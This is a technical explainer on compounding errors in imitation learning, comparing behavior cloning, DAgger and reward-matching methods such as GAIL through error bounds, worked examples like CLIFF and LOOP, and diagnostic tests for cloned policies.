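# Live expert queries or learned rewards: choosing a remedy for compounding errors in imitation learning

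## Cloning, compounding errors and three kinds of access

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a task by copying an expert. Engineers use it when good behavior is easier to show than to write down. Many people can drive, for example, but nobody has a satisfactory formula for good driving. Engineers have used imitation learning to train robots, self-driving cars, game-playing programs and, more recently, language models that carry out long tasks.

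The simplest method, behavior cloning, fits a model to the expert's recorded choices. Its best-known weakness is that errors compound when the model acts for itself. A small mistake takes it somewhere the expert never went, where it has no examples to follow, and it makes more mistakes. Researchers have developed two broad families of remedy. In DAgger and its successors, an expert remains available during training and supplies the right action in the situations the learner reaches. In inverse reinforcement learning and generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the learner has only the recordings, but it can practice in the environment or in a simulator. Both remedies require considerably more resources than cloning, so it helps to know first how severe the compounding errors are.

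### A car in its lane

A car that must stay in its lane can illustrate the basic terms. At each step, a tenth of a second long, the car's state is its distance from the center of the lane, its heading, its speed and the bend of the road ahead. A real system receives a camera image instead, and much of the theory treats that image as if it were the state. The action is a steering angle. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. The horizon, T, is the number of steps in one episode, so a ten-second drive has T = 100. The reward is a score for each step, here 1 if the car is inside the lane and 0 if it is outside.

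The learner never observes those rewards. It gets N trajectories from an expert, each recording the states the expert passed through and the actions the expert took. The expert here is a careful human driver, but a scripted controller or an already trained policy can also fill the role (Santana, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025). The learner's score is the imitation gap, which is the expert's expected total reward minus the learner's. If the human never leaves the lane, the gap is the expected number of steps the learner spends outside it.

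### A good exam result and a bad driver

Behavior cloning is supervised learning of the expert's actions on the states the expert visited. The engineer cuts the N trajectories into pairs of a state s and an action a, picks a model (these days usually a neural network), and adjusts it to make one number small:

average of ℓ(π(s), a) over all recorded pairs (s, a)

Here π is the learner's policy and ℓ measures how far its action is from the expert's. For a steering angle, ℓ is typically the squared difference. For a choice among a few buttons, it is minus the logarithm of the probability the policy gives the expert's button. To check the result, the engineer computes the same average on recordings kept out of training.

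Held-out data is a fair test for a program that labels photographs, because its answers don't affect which photograph comes next. But a car's steering affects what the car sees next, so the learner will face the states its own steering leads to, while the held-out recordings contain the expert's states. This difference is called covariate shift.

Dean Pomerleau encountered the problem around 1990 with ALVINN, a small neural network that drove a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. He explains in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that a person who steers down the middle of the road never shows the network how to get back there, so better demonstrations contain less about recovery. Pomerleau therefore generated the missing examples. Software shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, in which the van appeared to be up to 1.25 meters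 off its line or turned up to 6 degrees from it, and a simple steering model calculated the correction for each. This worked well, but it requires a task where geometry alone gives the right action for situations nobody demonstrated.

Recent measurements on the same task show that the policy with the lowest held-out error can be the worst driver. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) trained three steering policies at comma.ai, a company that makes driver-assistance software. They cloned one from recorded human driving and trained the other two in simulators, on states that the policies' own steering had produced. On 1,500 held-out stretches of human driving, the clone had the smallest error, 0.361 against 0.369 and 0.394. The team then had each policy steer a simulated car that started slightly off its line. The clone settled into a good lane position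 in 5 of 24 scenarios, while the other two did so in all 24. In a lane-change test, the clone completed 8 of 20, and the others completed 20 and 19.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained many driving networks in a simulated town and found only a weak correlation between prediction error and driving quality. Two networks with the same average error could drive very differently, partly because an average doesn't show how errors are distributed over time. Errors that fall randomly left and right make a car wobble around its line, while errors of the same size that all fall to the left take it off the road.

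Feedback can also come through the model's inputs. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car whose policy takes its previous action as an input. In the recordings, a driver who braked a moment ago is nearly always still braking, so repeating the last action predicts the expert very well. When the policy drives, one mistaken touch of the brake becomes an input to the next decision, and the car keeps braking.

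More demonstrations do not necessarily improve a clone's play. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) cloned a trained policy for Klask, a tabletop game in which two players move magnetic pegs to knock a ball into a goal. As the demonstrations grew from 80,000 steps to 5 million, the clone's fit to held-out expert actions (R², where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.44 to 0.67, but its shortfall in play stayed at roughly 0.015 goals per episode. Compounding errors would be expected to produce this pattern, but a Klask opponent also pushes the game into unusual positions, and the experiment did not separate the two causes.

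### Counting the loss

We can get a first estimate of how much compounding errors hurt by counting lost steps for the lane-keeping car. Suppose the learner picks a wrong action with probability ε = 0.01 at each step. Suppose also, as a worst case, that its first error takes the car off the road, so that step and every later one count as lost.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, set out the sum. The first error falls on step t if the learner gets t − 1 steps right and then one wrong, which has probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). It costs that step and all the later ones, T − t + 1 in total. Multiplying and adding over all t gives the expected loss:

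Tε + (T − 1)ε(1 − ε) + … + ε(1 − ε)^(T−1)

The same total is easier to see step by step. Step t is lost if an error has happened by then, which has a probability of about tε while errors are rare. Adding ε, 2ε, 3ε and so on up to Tε gives about εT²/2. The total grows with the square of the horizon because a longer drive has more steps where an error can happen and more steps left to lose after each error.

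For comparison, take a forgiving road on which each error costs only its own step. The expected loss is then εT. With ε = 0.01:

| Steps in the episode (T) | Loss if each error costs one step | Loss if everything after the first error is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 |
| 500 | 5 | 402 |

Doubling the episode from 10 steps to 20 nearly quadruples the loss in the last column. Lengthening it fivefold, from 20 to 100, multiplies the loss by about 19 rather than the 25 that purely quadratic growth would give, because a car cannot lose more steps than the episode has. By 500 steps the learner has almost certainly crashed, and the loss is most of the drive. The loss therefore grows quadratically only while εT is small, which is also when a cloned policy looks good enough to deploy.

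### The classical bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that quadratic growth is the most that cloning can suffer, whatever the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step:

imitation gap ≤ εT²

In this formula, ε is the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the learner stays on the expert's path until its first wrong action. The probability that it ever leaves that path is therefore at most ε summed over T steps, or εT. By leaving, it can lose at most the whole episode's reward, T, so its expected loss is at most εT².

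That argument only works if ε is measured on the expert's states. Spencer and colleagues credit the bound to the same theorem but misprint it, with ε measured on the learner's own states. The misprinted bound is true but weaker than it needs to be. A learner that errs at rate ε on its own states makes εT errors per episode, so the gap is at most μεT, where μ, the recoverability constant, is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert acts from then on. Held-out demonstrations give the error on the expert's states, but measuring it on the learner's states requires letting the learner act and finding out what the expert would have done.

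Ross and colleagues call the quadratic bound tight because there are problems where a policy with error ε loses on the order of εT². However, Rajaraman and colleagues noticed that behavior cloning would solve the example Ross and Bagnell constructed perfectly from a single expert trajectory. The example therefore shows how much a policy with error ε can lose, but not that cloning would produce such a policy. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, go further and give conditions under which cloning's loss grows only linearly with the horizon.

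The bound counts each action as right or wrong, which suits discrete actions, such as pressing a button, better than continuous ones, such as turning a steering wheel. No network reproduces a real-valued angle exactly, so on a strict count ε is close to 1 and the bound is uninformative. Engineers instead measure the distance between angles, but small distances can grow very fast. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) includes a theorem in which the error of a cloned policy compounds as 2^T, as if each step could double the deviation. With at most 1 reward per step, the total loss still cannot exceed T, but a tiny error can reach that limit in a few dozen steps.

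### Can the learner represent the expert?

Whether more demonstrations can shrink ε depends on the model. An expert is realizable if the learner's model class can represent the expert's policy exactly, and misspecified otherwise. With a realizable expert and enough data, ε goes to zero, and so does εT². For this case, Spencer and colleagues recommend collecting as much data as possible and using a sufficiently broad class of policies. With a misspecified expert, some error remains however many trajectories the engineer collects, and it will compound over a long enough horizon.

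A clone may fail to match its expert because its network is too small, but missing information is probably the more common cause. In Codevilla and colleagues' simulated town, the expert was an automatic driver with access to the exact map and the exact position of every car and pedestrian, while the learner had only a camera image and its own speed. If a parked van hides a pedestrian from the camera, no amount of training will let the learner react to that pedestrian as the expert does. In Klask, an R² of 0.67 after 5 million steps suggests that the clone, a network with two layers of 64 units, could not represent its expert, though randomness in the expert's play could produce the same score.

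Much of the theory nevertheless assumes a realizable expert. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) lists this and unlimited expert data as assumptions that are often untrue in practice. Unlimited data is hard to assume when people have to steer a robot by hand for every demonstration.

### Three kinds of access

A project's options for dealing with compounding errors depend on what it has besides a model. For the car, the minimum is a set of recorded camera images and the matching steering angles. Cloning needs only these recordings, as do additions such as Pomerleau's shifted images. A second project has the recordings and somewhere to practice, either a simulator or a closed track. A third has somewhere to practice and a live expert, who can say during training what the right action was in states the learner reached. Rajaraman and colleagues divide the theory along similar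 lines, but in their middle case the learner knows the exact probability that each action leads to each next state, whereas a simulator only lets it try actions and see what happens.

DAgger belongs to the third project. The current policy drives, and the expert gives the right action for each state the policy reached. The engineer adds these labeled states to the data, retrains the policy on everything collected so far, and repeats the round.

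Inverse reinforcement learning suits the second kind of access. It infers a reward function that explains the recorded behavior, then trains a policy on that reward by trial and error. No one has to consult the expert again, but many versions need a great deal of computation because they solve a full reinforcement learning problem each time they adjust the reward.

GAIL uses the same access but does not search for a reward as a separate step. It trains a discriminator to tell the learner's behavior from the expert's, and trains the policy to make the two indistinguishable. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) defines a setting in which the learner has trajectories from the expert but cannot query the expert for more and receives no reward signal.

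According to Santana, DAgger and GAIL balance expert supervision and practice differently. DAgger takes up an expert's time, while GAIL needs a lot of trial and error, which is slow in a simulator and potentially dangerous in a real car.

Some projects do not fit neatly into one of these groups. The two successful policies at comma.ai learned in simulators, on states they had reached themselves, with a correct action for every step, as in the third project. But a second network trained on recorded driving, not a human, supplied those actions. During training, this network had access to where the real driver had ended up a few seconds later, so it could always steer back toward that point. It seems that a team with enough recordings and a good enough simulator can build its own live expert, at least for keeping a car in its lane.

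## What each kind of access can guarantee

A team that already has recordings needs to know what a simulator or a live expert would add. In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) gave an answer that does not depend on the choice of algorithm. They grouped imitation methods by how each one compares the learner with the expert, then worked out how much reward a policy can lose while still doing well on each comparison.

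Because the learner doesn't observe the reward, Swamy and colleagues compare its moments with the expert's. A moment is the expected value of some function of states and actions, such as the car's average distance from the center of its lane or the share of time it spends braking. If the learner's moments match the expert's for every function that might be the reward, the learner earns the same total reward as the expert, whichever of those functions is the real one.

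### Swapping drivers at step k

For a learner that can practice, the comparison comes straight from the definition of the imitation gap. Write J(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π, and π_E for the expert's policy. Then:

J(π_E) − J(π) = expected sum of r(s, a) on the expert's drives − expected sum of r(s, a) on the learner's drives

The reward r is unknown, but the learner can try out candidates. For any candidate, the recordings give the expert's total reward and practice drives give the learner's. These totals are called reward moments, and inverse reinforcement learning and GAIL both match the learner's to the expert's.

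Cloning and DAgger compare single actions instead of whole drives, so the analysis has to split the gap into one piece per action. Imagine a drive on which the learner steers for the first k steps and the expert takes over for the rest, and call its expected total reward M(k). M(0) is the expert's own score and M(T) is the learner's, so:

J(π_E) − J(π) = [M(0) − M(1)] + [M(1) − M(2)] + … + [M(T−1) − M(T)]

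Everything between the first and last terms cancels. Now take one bracket, M(t−1) − M(t). On both drives the learner steers through step t − 1 and the expert steers from step t + 1 onward, so the only difference is who acts at step t. Write Q_E(s, a) for the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and letting the expert drive from then on. This is an action value. The bracket is the average of Q_E(s, a_E) − Q_E(s, a), where a_E is the expert's action and a the learner's. Adding up the brackets gives:

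J(π_E) − J(π) = sum over t of the average of Q_E(s, a_E) − Q_E(s, a), over the states s that the **learner** reaches at step t

This is the performance difference lemma. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1960 book by Ronald Howard and a 2002 paper by Sham Kakade and John Langford. Ross and colleagues used the same series of swaps to prove the μεT bound from the previous section.

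The swap also works the other way round. Let the expert steer for the first k steps and the learner finish the drive. The same cancellation gives:

J(π_E) − J(π) = sum over t of the average of Q_π(s, a_E) − Q_π(s, a), over the states s that the **expert** reaches at step t

Here Q_π(s, a) is the expected total reward if action a is taken in state s and the learner drives afterwards. Both sums equal the gap exactly. The sum over the learner's states fits DAgger, and the sum over the expert's states fits cloning. The difficulty for cloning is that Q_π depends on how well the learner drives after the action.

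### Three games against a discriminator

The learner knows neither the reward nor the action values, so Swamy and colleagues put the worst candidate in their place. Each comparison then becomes a game. A discriminator picks a cost function f that makes the learner look as bad as possible next to the expert, and the learner picks a policy that keeps the difference small. The payoffs, averaged over the T steps, are:

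- Reward matching: f(s, a) on the learner's drives, minus f(s, a) on the expert's drives.
- Cloning: f(s, a) minus f(s, a_E), on states from the expert's drives.
- Live expert: f(s, a) minus f(s, a_E), on states from the learner's drives.

A learner that can represent the expert's policy can bring any of these payoffs to zero by copying it.

Ordinary cloning and DAgger have no discriminator and minimize a fixed loss. *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning* (Swamy, 2021) treats a fixed loss as a discriminator limited to one function. Restricting the discriminator cannot improve the worst case, so any limit on the full game also applies to these simpler methods. The full game's guarantees, however, carry over only if the loss is large wherever the true cost is large.

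Swamy and colleagues illustrate the danger with a simulated drone in a forest. Their expert sometimes passed trees on the left and sometimes on the right. DAgger learned the average of the two, so the drone flew into the first tree, even though DAgger could query the expert. In a variant called DAeQuIL, a discriminator chose a new loss in each round, and the drone got through. This worked partly because the researchers gave the discriminator functions that depended on whether the drone missed the tree, not on which side it passed.

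They also show how to solve the games. One player changes its strategy slowly, taking all earlier rounds into account, while the other makes its strongest reply to the latest move. If the learner is the slow player, its average payoff, which it tries to minimize, approaches that of the best single policy over many rounds. That policy's payoff is at most zero because the learner could have chosen the expert's policy. At least one of the learner's policies must do no worse than its average, even against the strongest discriminator. The number of rounds needed grows only polynomially with T and with the precision required, but this count leaves out the computation needed to find each strongest reply, which can be most of the total.

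### Steps times stakes

Suppose the learner has solved its game to within ε, meaning that no discriminator can raise the payoff above ε. To compare the games fairly, we rescale the functions in each so that their values for any two actions, or any two states in the reward game, differ by at most 1. Undoing the rescaling then gives the guarantee.

In the reward game, one step's reward varies by at most 1, so T steps cost at most εT. In the cloning game, one action can change Q_π by as much as T, because the learner may fail for the entire rest of the episode. T steps at up to εT each make εT². In the live-expert game, one action can change Q_E by at most μ, the recoverability constant, and the total is μεT. (Swamy and colleagues let rewards run from −1 to 1, which adds constant factors.)

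| What the learner matches | Needs besides recordings | Examples | Gap is at most | Gap can be at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward moments on its own drives | Practice | GAIL, inverse reinforcement learning | order εT | order εT |
| Action-value moments on the expert's states | Nothing | Behavior cloning | order εT² | order εT² |
| Action-value moments on its own states | Practice and a live expert | DAgger | order μεT | order εT |

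The upper bound for cloning is the same as the classical one. In the cloning game, a discriminator free to pick any function measures the learner's average rate of wrong actions on the expert's states, which is how Ross and Bagnell defined ε. The lower bounds have the same weakness as Ross and Bagnell's example, since they don't show whether training would ever produce such a bad policy.

### A cliff and a loop

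Swamy and colleagues prove the lower bounds on a small task they call CLIFF. At the start, one action is safe and the other sends the learner off a cliff, into a state it can never leave. The learner loses one point for the bad action and another for every step it spends in that state. In this example, T = 100 and ε = 0.001.

The cloning game counts errors only in the states the expert visits. The expert is at the starting point for one step in 100, so a learner that takes the wrong action there with probability 0.1 has an average error of 0.1/100 = 0.001, which is low enough to solve the game to the required precision. When the learner acts for itself, it falls in one episode out of ten and loses all 100 points, for an expected loss of 10, or εT². If the same average error were spread evenly along a cliff edge 100 steps long, the expected loss would be about 4.9, because the learner loses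 fewer points when it falls later.

The reward game compares whole episodes, so the same learner does badly in it. The learner spends about a tenth of its steps at the bottom and the expert spends none, so a discriminator that uses "being at the bottom" as its cost function gets a payoff of about 0.1, a hundred times the allowed 0.001. To bring the payoff down to 0.001, the learner has to cut its chance of falling to 0.001, which reduces its expected loss to 0.1, or εT.

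On CLIFF, querying a live expert does no better than cloning. The learner passes the starting point once per episode, so a 0.1 chance of disagreeing with the expert there again averages out to 0.001. The learner can ask for advice at the bottom, but no action gets it out. Since one mistake loses everything, μ equals T and μεT is 10, exactly what this learner loses. The table's lower bound of εT is therefore too optimistic for live queries when mistakes are permanent.

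In LOOP, which Swamy and colleagues borrowed from Ross and colleagues, the goal is to spend time in one state. A wrong action leads to another state, which the expert never visits, and one right action leads back. A clone has no example of that right action, so it may choose wrongly until the episode ends and lose as much as it would on CLIFF. A learner with a live expert reaches the unfamiliar state during training, queries the expert there and learns the way back. Each error then loses one step, so if the learner still errs once in a thousand steps, its expected loss over 100 steps is 0.1.

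| Game solved to ε = 0.001, with T = 100 | Loss on CLIFF, up to about | Loss on LOOP, up to about |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 10 | 10 |
| Live expert | 10 | 0.1 |
| Reward matching | 0.1 | 0.1 |

### How far an expert can recover

Whether a live expert is worth using thus depends heavily on μ. A task has recoverability μ if, in every state and for every action a, Q_E(s, a) differs by less than μ from the average Q_E of the expert's own choice in that state. Because the true reward is unknown, Swamy and colleagues require this for every candidate reward. LOOP has μ = 1, while CLIFF requires μ to be at least T.

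They also give a more intuitive condition. A task is μ-recoverable if, after the learner takes any action and the expert acts for the next μ − 1 steps, the chances of being in each state are the same as if the expert had acted for all μ steps. Suppose a careful driver can undo any single wrong steering command within three seconds, or 30 steps. Then μ is about 30, whether the drive lasts a minute or an hour. On a mountain road with no guardrail, one wrong command can end the drive, so μ can be as large as the number of steps in the whole drive.

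The constant μ depends on the expert as well as the road. It is larger for a driver who recovers slowly from a skid than for one who recovers quickly, so the same number of corrections gives a weaker guarantee when they come from the driver who recovers slowly.

μ also depends on what counts as reward. Ross and colleagues point out that if the score only counts disagreements with the expert, μ can never exceed 1. This is true even on CLIFF, where a learner at the bottom of the ravine would get a perfect score for steering as the expert would there. So a small μ is only reassuring when the reward includes the damage the project is meant to avoid.

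### When a live expert cannot help

Swamy and colleagues also prove a result (Lemma 7) for tasks where mistakes are permanent. Their example has two states. In the good state, the expert always takes the action that keeps it there. The other action leads to a bad state, where the only available action keeps the learner there and every step adds 1 to the loss. Let κ be the probability that the learner takes the wrong action at any step in the good state. Its expected loss is the sum from the previous section for a car whose first error takes it off the road, except for a one-step difference in when the loss begins. For small κ, this is about κT²/2. With κ = 0.001, the learner loses on average 4.8 steps out of 100, or 18.6 out of 200.

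More help from the expert would not change this. The learner already has a label for the good state, and in the bad state there is no choice to advise on. The learner has to err less often as episodes get longer. To keep the loss over 100 steps to 0.1, it can make only about one error in 50,000 steps. In general, κ has to shrink in proportion to 1/T for the loss to grow only linearly, and Swamy and colleagues concede that this can be hard in practice.

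Similarly, Rajaraman and colleagues (2020) constructed tasks in which every learner's loss grows with T², even if it can query the expert while acting. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, querying it does not improve on cloning's worst case. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) therefore assumed a bound on μ when they studied how much interaction helps in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*.

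These results make Swamy's summary of the bounds look too strong. Swamy reads the bounds as showing that a simulator or a live expert is both necessary and sufficient for learning policies that perform well. Lemma 7 gives a case where a live expert is not sufficient, at least at any fixed error rate. The experiments in *Of Moments and Matching* include cases where neither was necessary. On two simulated robot-control tasks, cloning matched the expert once it had enough recordings, which Swamy and colleagues take as a sign of little covariate shift. Practice did reduce the number of demonstrations needed on one of these tasks, HalfCheetah, where a reward-matching method called AdRIL learned a strong policy from far fewer.

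### What ε measures

Lemma 7 seems to contradict the bound for reward matching. The learner in the two-state example errs with probability 0.001 and loses 4.8 steps out of 100, but εT is only 0.1 when ε = 0.001.

There is no contradiction, because κ is a rate of wrong actions and ε is a game error. This learner spends on average 4.8% of its time in the bad state. A discriminator that picks that state as its cost function gets a payoff of 0.048, which comes to 4.8 over 100 steps. So ε in the reward game already includes the compounding. The linear bound is little more than the fact that a total over T steps is T times the average per step, which is true of any policy, however badly its errors compound.

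Reading across the table at a single value of ε is therefore misleading, because the same policy can have a different error in each game. The clone that falls off the cliff one time in ten has an error of 0.001 in the cloning game and about 0.1 in the reward game, but it loses 10 points either way. Practice changes the training signal. The clone's training error doesn't reveal the falls, so training stops without correcting them. A reward-matching learner's falls show up in its training signal, so training can continue until it stops falling.

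Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, found the same difference between cloning and GAIL using a different analysis, and interpreted it more cautiously. They studied tasks without a fixed end, in which each step counts γ times as much as the one before. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) then serves as the horizon, so γ = 0.99 corresponds to about 100 steps. In their analysis, the worst-case loss grows with the square of this horizon for cloning and linearly for GAIL.

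For cloning, however, their ε measures how much the two policies' choices of action differ on the expert's states, while for GAIL it measures how much the policies differ in both the states they visit and the actions they take there. Xu and colleagues say that the result does not by itself make GAIL better overall. GAIL is better if both methods can reach similar values of their respective ε, which depends on how hard each game is to solve.

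### How hard each game is to solve

Reward matching has the best bound, but its game is arguably the hardest to solve because the learner has to search over entire trajectories, whose number can grow exponentially with T. The learner may also have to discover how the environment works.

Viano and colleagues show this with a family of two-step tasks. They give the learner the true reward function, let it act in the environment, and let it query the expert in every state it reaches. The learner may still need on the order of X/g practice rounds to bring the expected gap below a target g, where X is roughly the number of states. With 1,000 states and a target of 0.1, that is on the order of 10,000 rounds. The learner knows from the reward which states are good but not which actions lead to them, so it has to find this out one starting state at a time, by trying an action or asking the expert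 for one.

This is a worst case, and real environments have regularities that a network can exploit. For example, steering left has much the same effect on one stretch of road as on the next. Still, the εT guarantee in the table applies to a policy once someone has found it, and doesn't limit how much work it takes to find one.

The cloning game is easiest for a learner that copies actions directly and can represent the expert, since the learner doesn't have to act in the environment and the expert's states stay fixed throughout training. If the learner instead plays the game as Swamy and colleagues wrote it, with a discriminator choosing among action values, the discriminator has to cover Q_π, the learner's expected return after each action, which changes whenever the policy does.

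*Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025) presents SPOIL, a method that can match any expert's performance to within a gap g from recordings alone. The amount of data it needs grows with 1/g² in the simplest case and 1/g⁴ more generally. But it assumes that the learner's model can represent the action values of every policy produced during training, which depends partly on the environment and not just on the size of the network.

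Weakening that assumption can make the problem unsolvable. Viano and colleagues built two tasks, each with three states and two steps, and gave the learner two candidate value functions, one of which was always the expert's. A learner that picks actions by their estimated value loses at least a quarter of a point on one of the tasks, no matter how many recordings it has. Some actions look equally good under the value function, so the learner has to choose among them at random. The expert takes only some of these actions, and the recordings don't show what happens after the others.

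With a live expert, the discriminator only has to cover Q_E, which stays the same as the learner improves. Viano and colleagues show that this is enough for a method that queries the expert on the learner's own states. But the states the learner visits still change whenever its policy changes.

DAgger handles this by training on the states of all its earlier policies together, so it solves a slightly different game. Swamy and colleagues show that the bound still holds if the learner can represent the expert. If it cannot, they require that a single policy in its class come within order ε of the expert on every distribution of states that the class could produce. This condition is hard to meet for a small network copying an expert with better sensors. Collecting fresh trajectories after every update would relax the condition but require many more practice drives.

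### The expert's moments are estimates too

The 2021 analysis also assumes that the learner knows the expert's moments exactly, as if it had unlimited recordings. With a finite number of recordings, a reward-matching learner can make mistakes by matching chance variation in the data. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes an expert whose one good action leads to either of two states with equal probability. If one state happens to appear more often in the recordings, the learner can match the recorded frequencies only by sometimes taking an action the expert never took.

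In a version of this task, the learner stays in whichever state it reaches first, and only one of the two states earns any reward. With 25 recorded trajectories, a 40% to 60% split could easily arise by chance. A learner that reproduced that split, with 60% of its runs in the state that earns nothing, would lose about 10 steps of reward out of 100. Cloning would get this task right almost immediately, because it only has to copy the one action it sees.

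In general, the worst-case loss from such noise scales as T/√N for reward matching and T²/N for cloning, and both grow with the number of states. Ignoring constants, for a task with two states and T = 100, reward matching has the smaller worst-case loss up to about 20,000 recorded trajectories, and cloning does beyond that.

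## Testing whether errors compound before paying for a remedy

Worst-case bounds describe the hardest possible tasks, and many real tasks are easier. A team can check whether errors compound on its own task by running a few tests on a cloned policy. These tests take little effort compared with either remedy, and they also indicate which remedy could work.

### Four tests on one clone

The basic test compares the clone's error rate on held-out recordings with its error rate on the states it reaches when it acts. To measure the second rate, the engineer lets the clone act, saves the states it reaches and asks the expert for the right action in a sample of them. Spencer and colleagues recommend this second rate as the standard score for imitation benchmarks. The test needs the expert only once, not in every round as DAgger does. If the true error rate is 1%, the measured rate will usually fall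 between 0.4% and 1.6% with 1,000 labeled states. The states should come from many different drives, because neighboring frames of one drive are nearly identical.

If the clone errs on 1% of the expert's states and 12% of its own, then some of its mistakes happen in situations at least 12 times as common on its own drives as on the expert's. The engineer can check whether the recordings cover those situations at all by looking up the most similar recorded states.

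The horizon test consists of running the same cloned policy on longer episodes and plotting its average loss at each step. If the reward is unknown, a rough substitute such as time outside the lane is enough. On a forgiving task, the average loss is about the same at step 500 as at step 5. If errors compound, it rises over the episode until most runs have failed.

Enlarging the model tests whether the expert is realizable, meaning that the learner can represent it. If a bigger network, longer training or more recordings keep reducing the held-out error toward zero, the expert probably is realizable. If the error levels off, the expert may be using information the learner lacks. Adding inputs can hurt performance, however. When Spencer and colleagues gave their clones the previous action as an input, the average score on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, fell from 5,349 to 4,451, though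 scores varied widely.

In the recovery test, the expert takes over in states where the clone has gone wrong. The reward lost relative to a drive by the expert alone gives a rough estimate of μ. This estimate is probably too low, because a sample can easily miss the worst mistake.

| Result | Likely meaning | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Low error on both sets of states | Little covariate shift | Keep the clone |
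| High error on both | The model has not learned the expert's policy | More data, a larger model or better sensors |
| High error only on the learner's states, which the recordings cover | Covariate shift with coverage | Reweight the recordings, using a simulator |
| High error only on the learner's states, which the recordings lack; the expert recovers | Covariate shift without coverage | A live expert, or practice with reward matching |
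| The same, but the expert cannot recover | Permanent mistakes | Prevent the first error; corrections come too late |

### Coverage and the three regimes

The distinction between covered and uncovered states comes from Spencer and colleagues, who sort tasks into three regimes. In the easy regime, the expert is realizable and cloning succeeds with enough data.

In what they call the Goldilocks regime, the learner cannot represent the expert, but the expert at least occasionally visits every state the learner reaches. Let C be the largest ratio between how often the learner visits a state and how often the expert does. If a human driver spends 1 step in 1,000 near the edge of the lane and the clone spends 50, C is at least 50. The clone's error on its own states is at most C times its error on the expert's, which gives:

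imitation gap ≤ the smaller of CμεT and εT²

With C = 50 and μ = 5, coverage improves on the classical bound only for drives longer than 250 steps.

In the hard regime, the expert is misspecified and the learner reaches states the expert never visits, so C is infinite. Spencer and colleagues argue that errors must then grow quadratically unless the learner repeatedly queries the expert. This claim is plausible for methods that learn from labeled actions, but too strong for methods that match rewards. In LOOP, for example, such a learner can find its way back by trial and error. CLIFF shows that queries are not always enough either.

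For the Goldilocks regime, Spencer and colleagues propose ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts), which needs recordings and a simulator but no further expert queries. The current policy drives in the simulator, and the algorithm estimates how often each recorded state occurs on those drives relative to the expert's. It then retrains the policy, weighting each recorded example by that ratio. In the lane example, frames near the edge get a weight of 50 and all others about 0.95, so a small network devotes more of its capacity to the edge. The new policy visits different states, so the procedure repeats, pooling the weighted examples from every round.

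If the estimated ratios are off by γ on average, the gap is at most μ(ε + γ)T, where ε is now the weighted error. In another version, a discriminator compares the states that follow the learner's and the expert's actions, and the bound becomes (ε + μγ)T. But weighting cannot add information, because it only changes how much each recorded frame counts. If the recordings contain only 20 frames near the edge, giving each a weight of 50 makes them count as 1,000, but the learner still has only 20 examples of what to do there.

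### Benchmarks that cloning already solves

The benchmark experiments in the same paper could not show whether ALICE works, because cloning left it little to improve. Spencer and colleagues trained clones on 25 expert trajectories per task and averaged the scores over seven runs:

| Simulated task | Expert | Clone |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 |
| Hopper | 3,554 | 3,258 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 | 5,349 |
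| HalfCheetah | 4,487 | 4,605 |
| Ant | 4,186 | 3,353 |

The clone falls well short of the expert only on Ant, where the performance of both varied a great deal. Tasks of this kind helped establish GAIL, whose inventors reported weak results for cloning. Spencer and colleagues repeated such experiments with stronger optimization and different networks, and cloning did reasonably well. Twenty-five trajectories is a fairly generous supply, so GAIL could still have an advantage with fewer. But a benchmark on which a well-tuned clone matches the expert can't show which remedy for compounding errors is better. Spencer and colleagues suggest comparing methods on a scale from a carefully tuned clone to a carefully tuned DAgger, rather than from random behavior to the expert.

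### Counting episodes instead of steps

Cloning's success on these tasks has a theoretical explanation. The classical bound multiplies an error rate per step by T², where T is the number of steps in an episode. Foster and colleagues removed one factor of T by counting the episodes that contain any mistake instead of using the error rate per step.

Suppose the expert always takes the same action in a given state, and the learner picks from a finite set of policies that includes the expert's. For each policy, let p be the probability that it disagrees with the expert at least once in an episode. As in the classical argument, the policy and the expert follow the same path until they first disagree, so p is the same on the expert's episodes as on the learner's. The calculation therefore needs no correction for covariate shift, and the gap is at most pT.

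A policy that disagrees with probability p matches all N recordings with probability (1 − p)^N, so the recordings limit how large p can be. With a million candidate policies and N = 1,000, there is less than a 5% chance that any policy with p above 1.7% matches them all. The gap is then at most 1.7 for T = 100 and 17 for T = 1,000. With an error rate of 1.7% per step, the classical bound is about 170 for T = 100, which is more than the whole drive is worth.

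This simple argument requires a policy that fits every recording exactly. Foster and colleagues obtain the same rate, up to constants, with log loss, which cloning normally uses for discrete actions. Their guarantee also allows an imperfect fit, but it depends on the error summed over a whole trajectory. If the policy has a fixed error per step, the sum grows with T and the guarantee becomes quadratic again.

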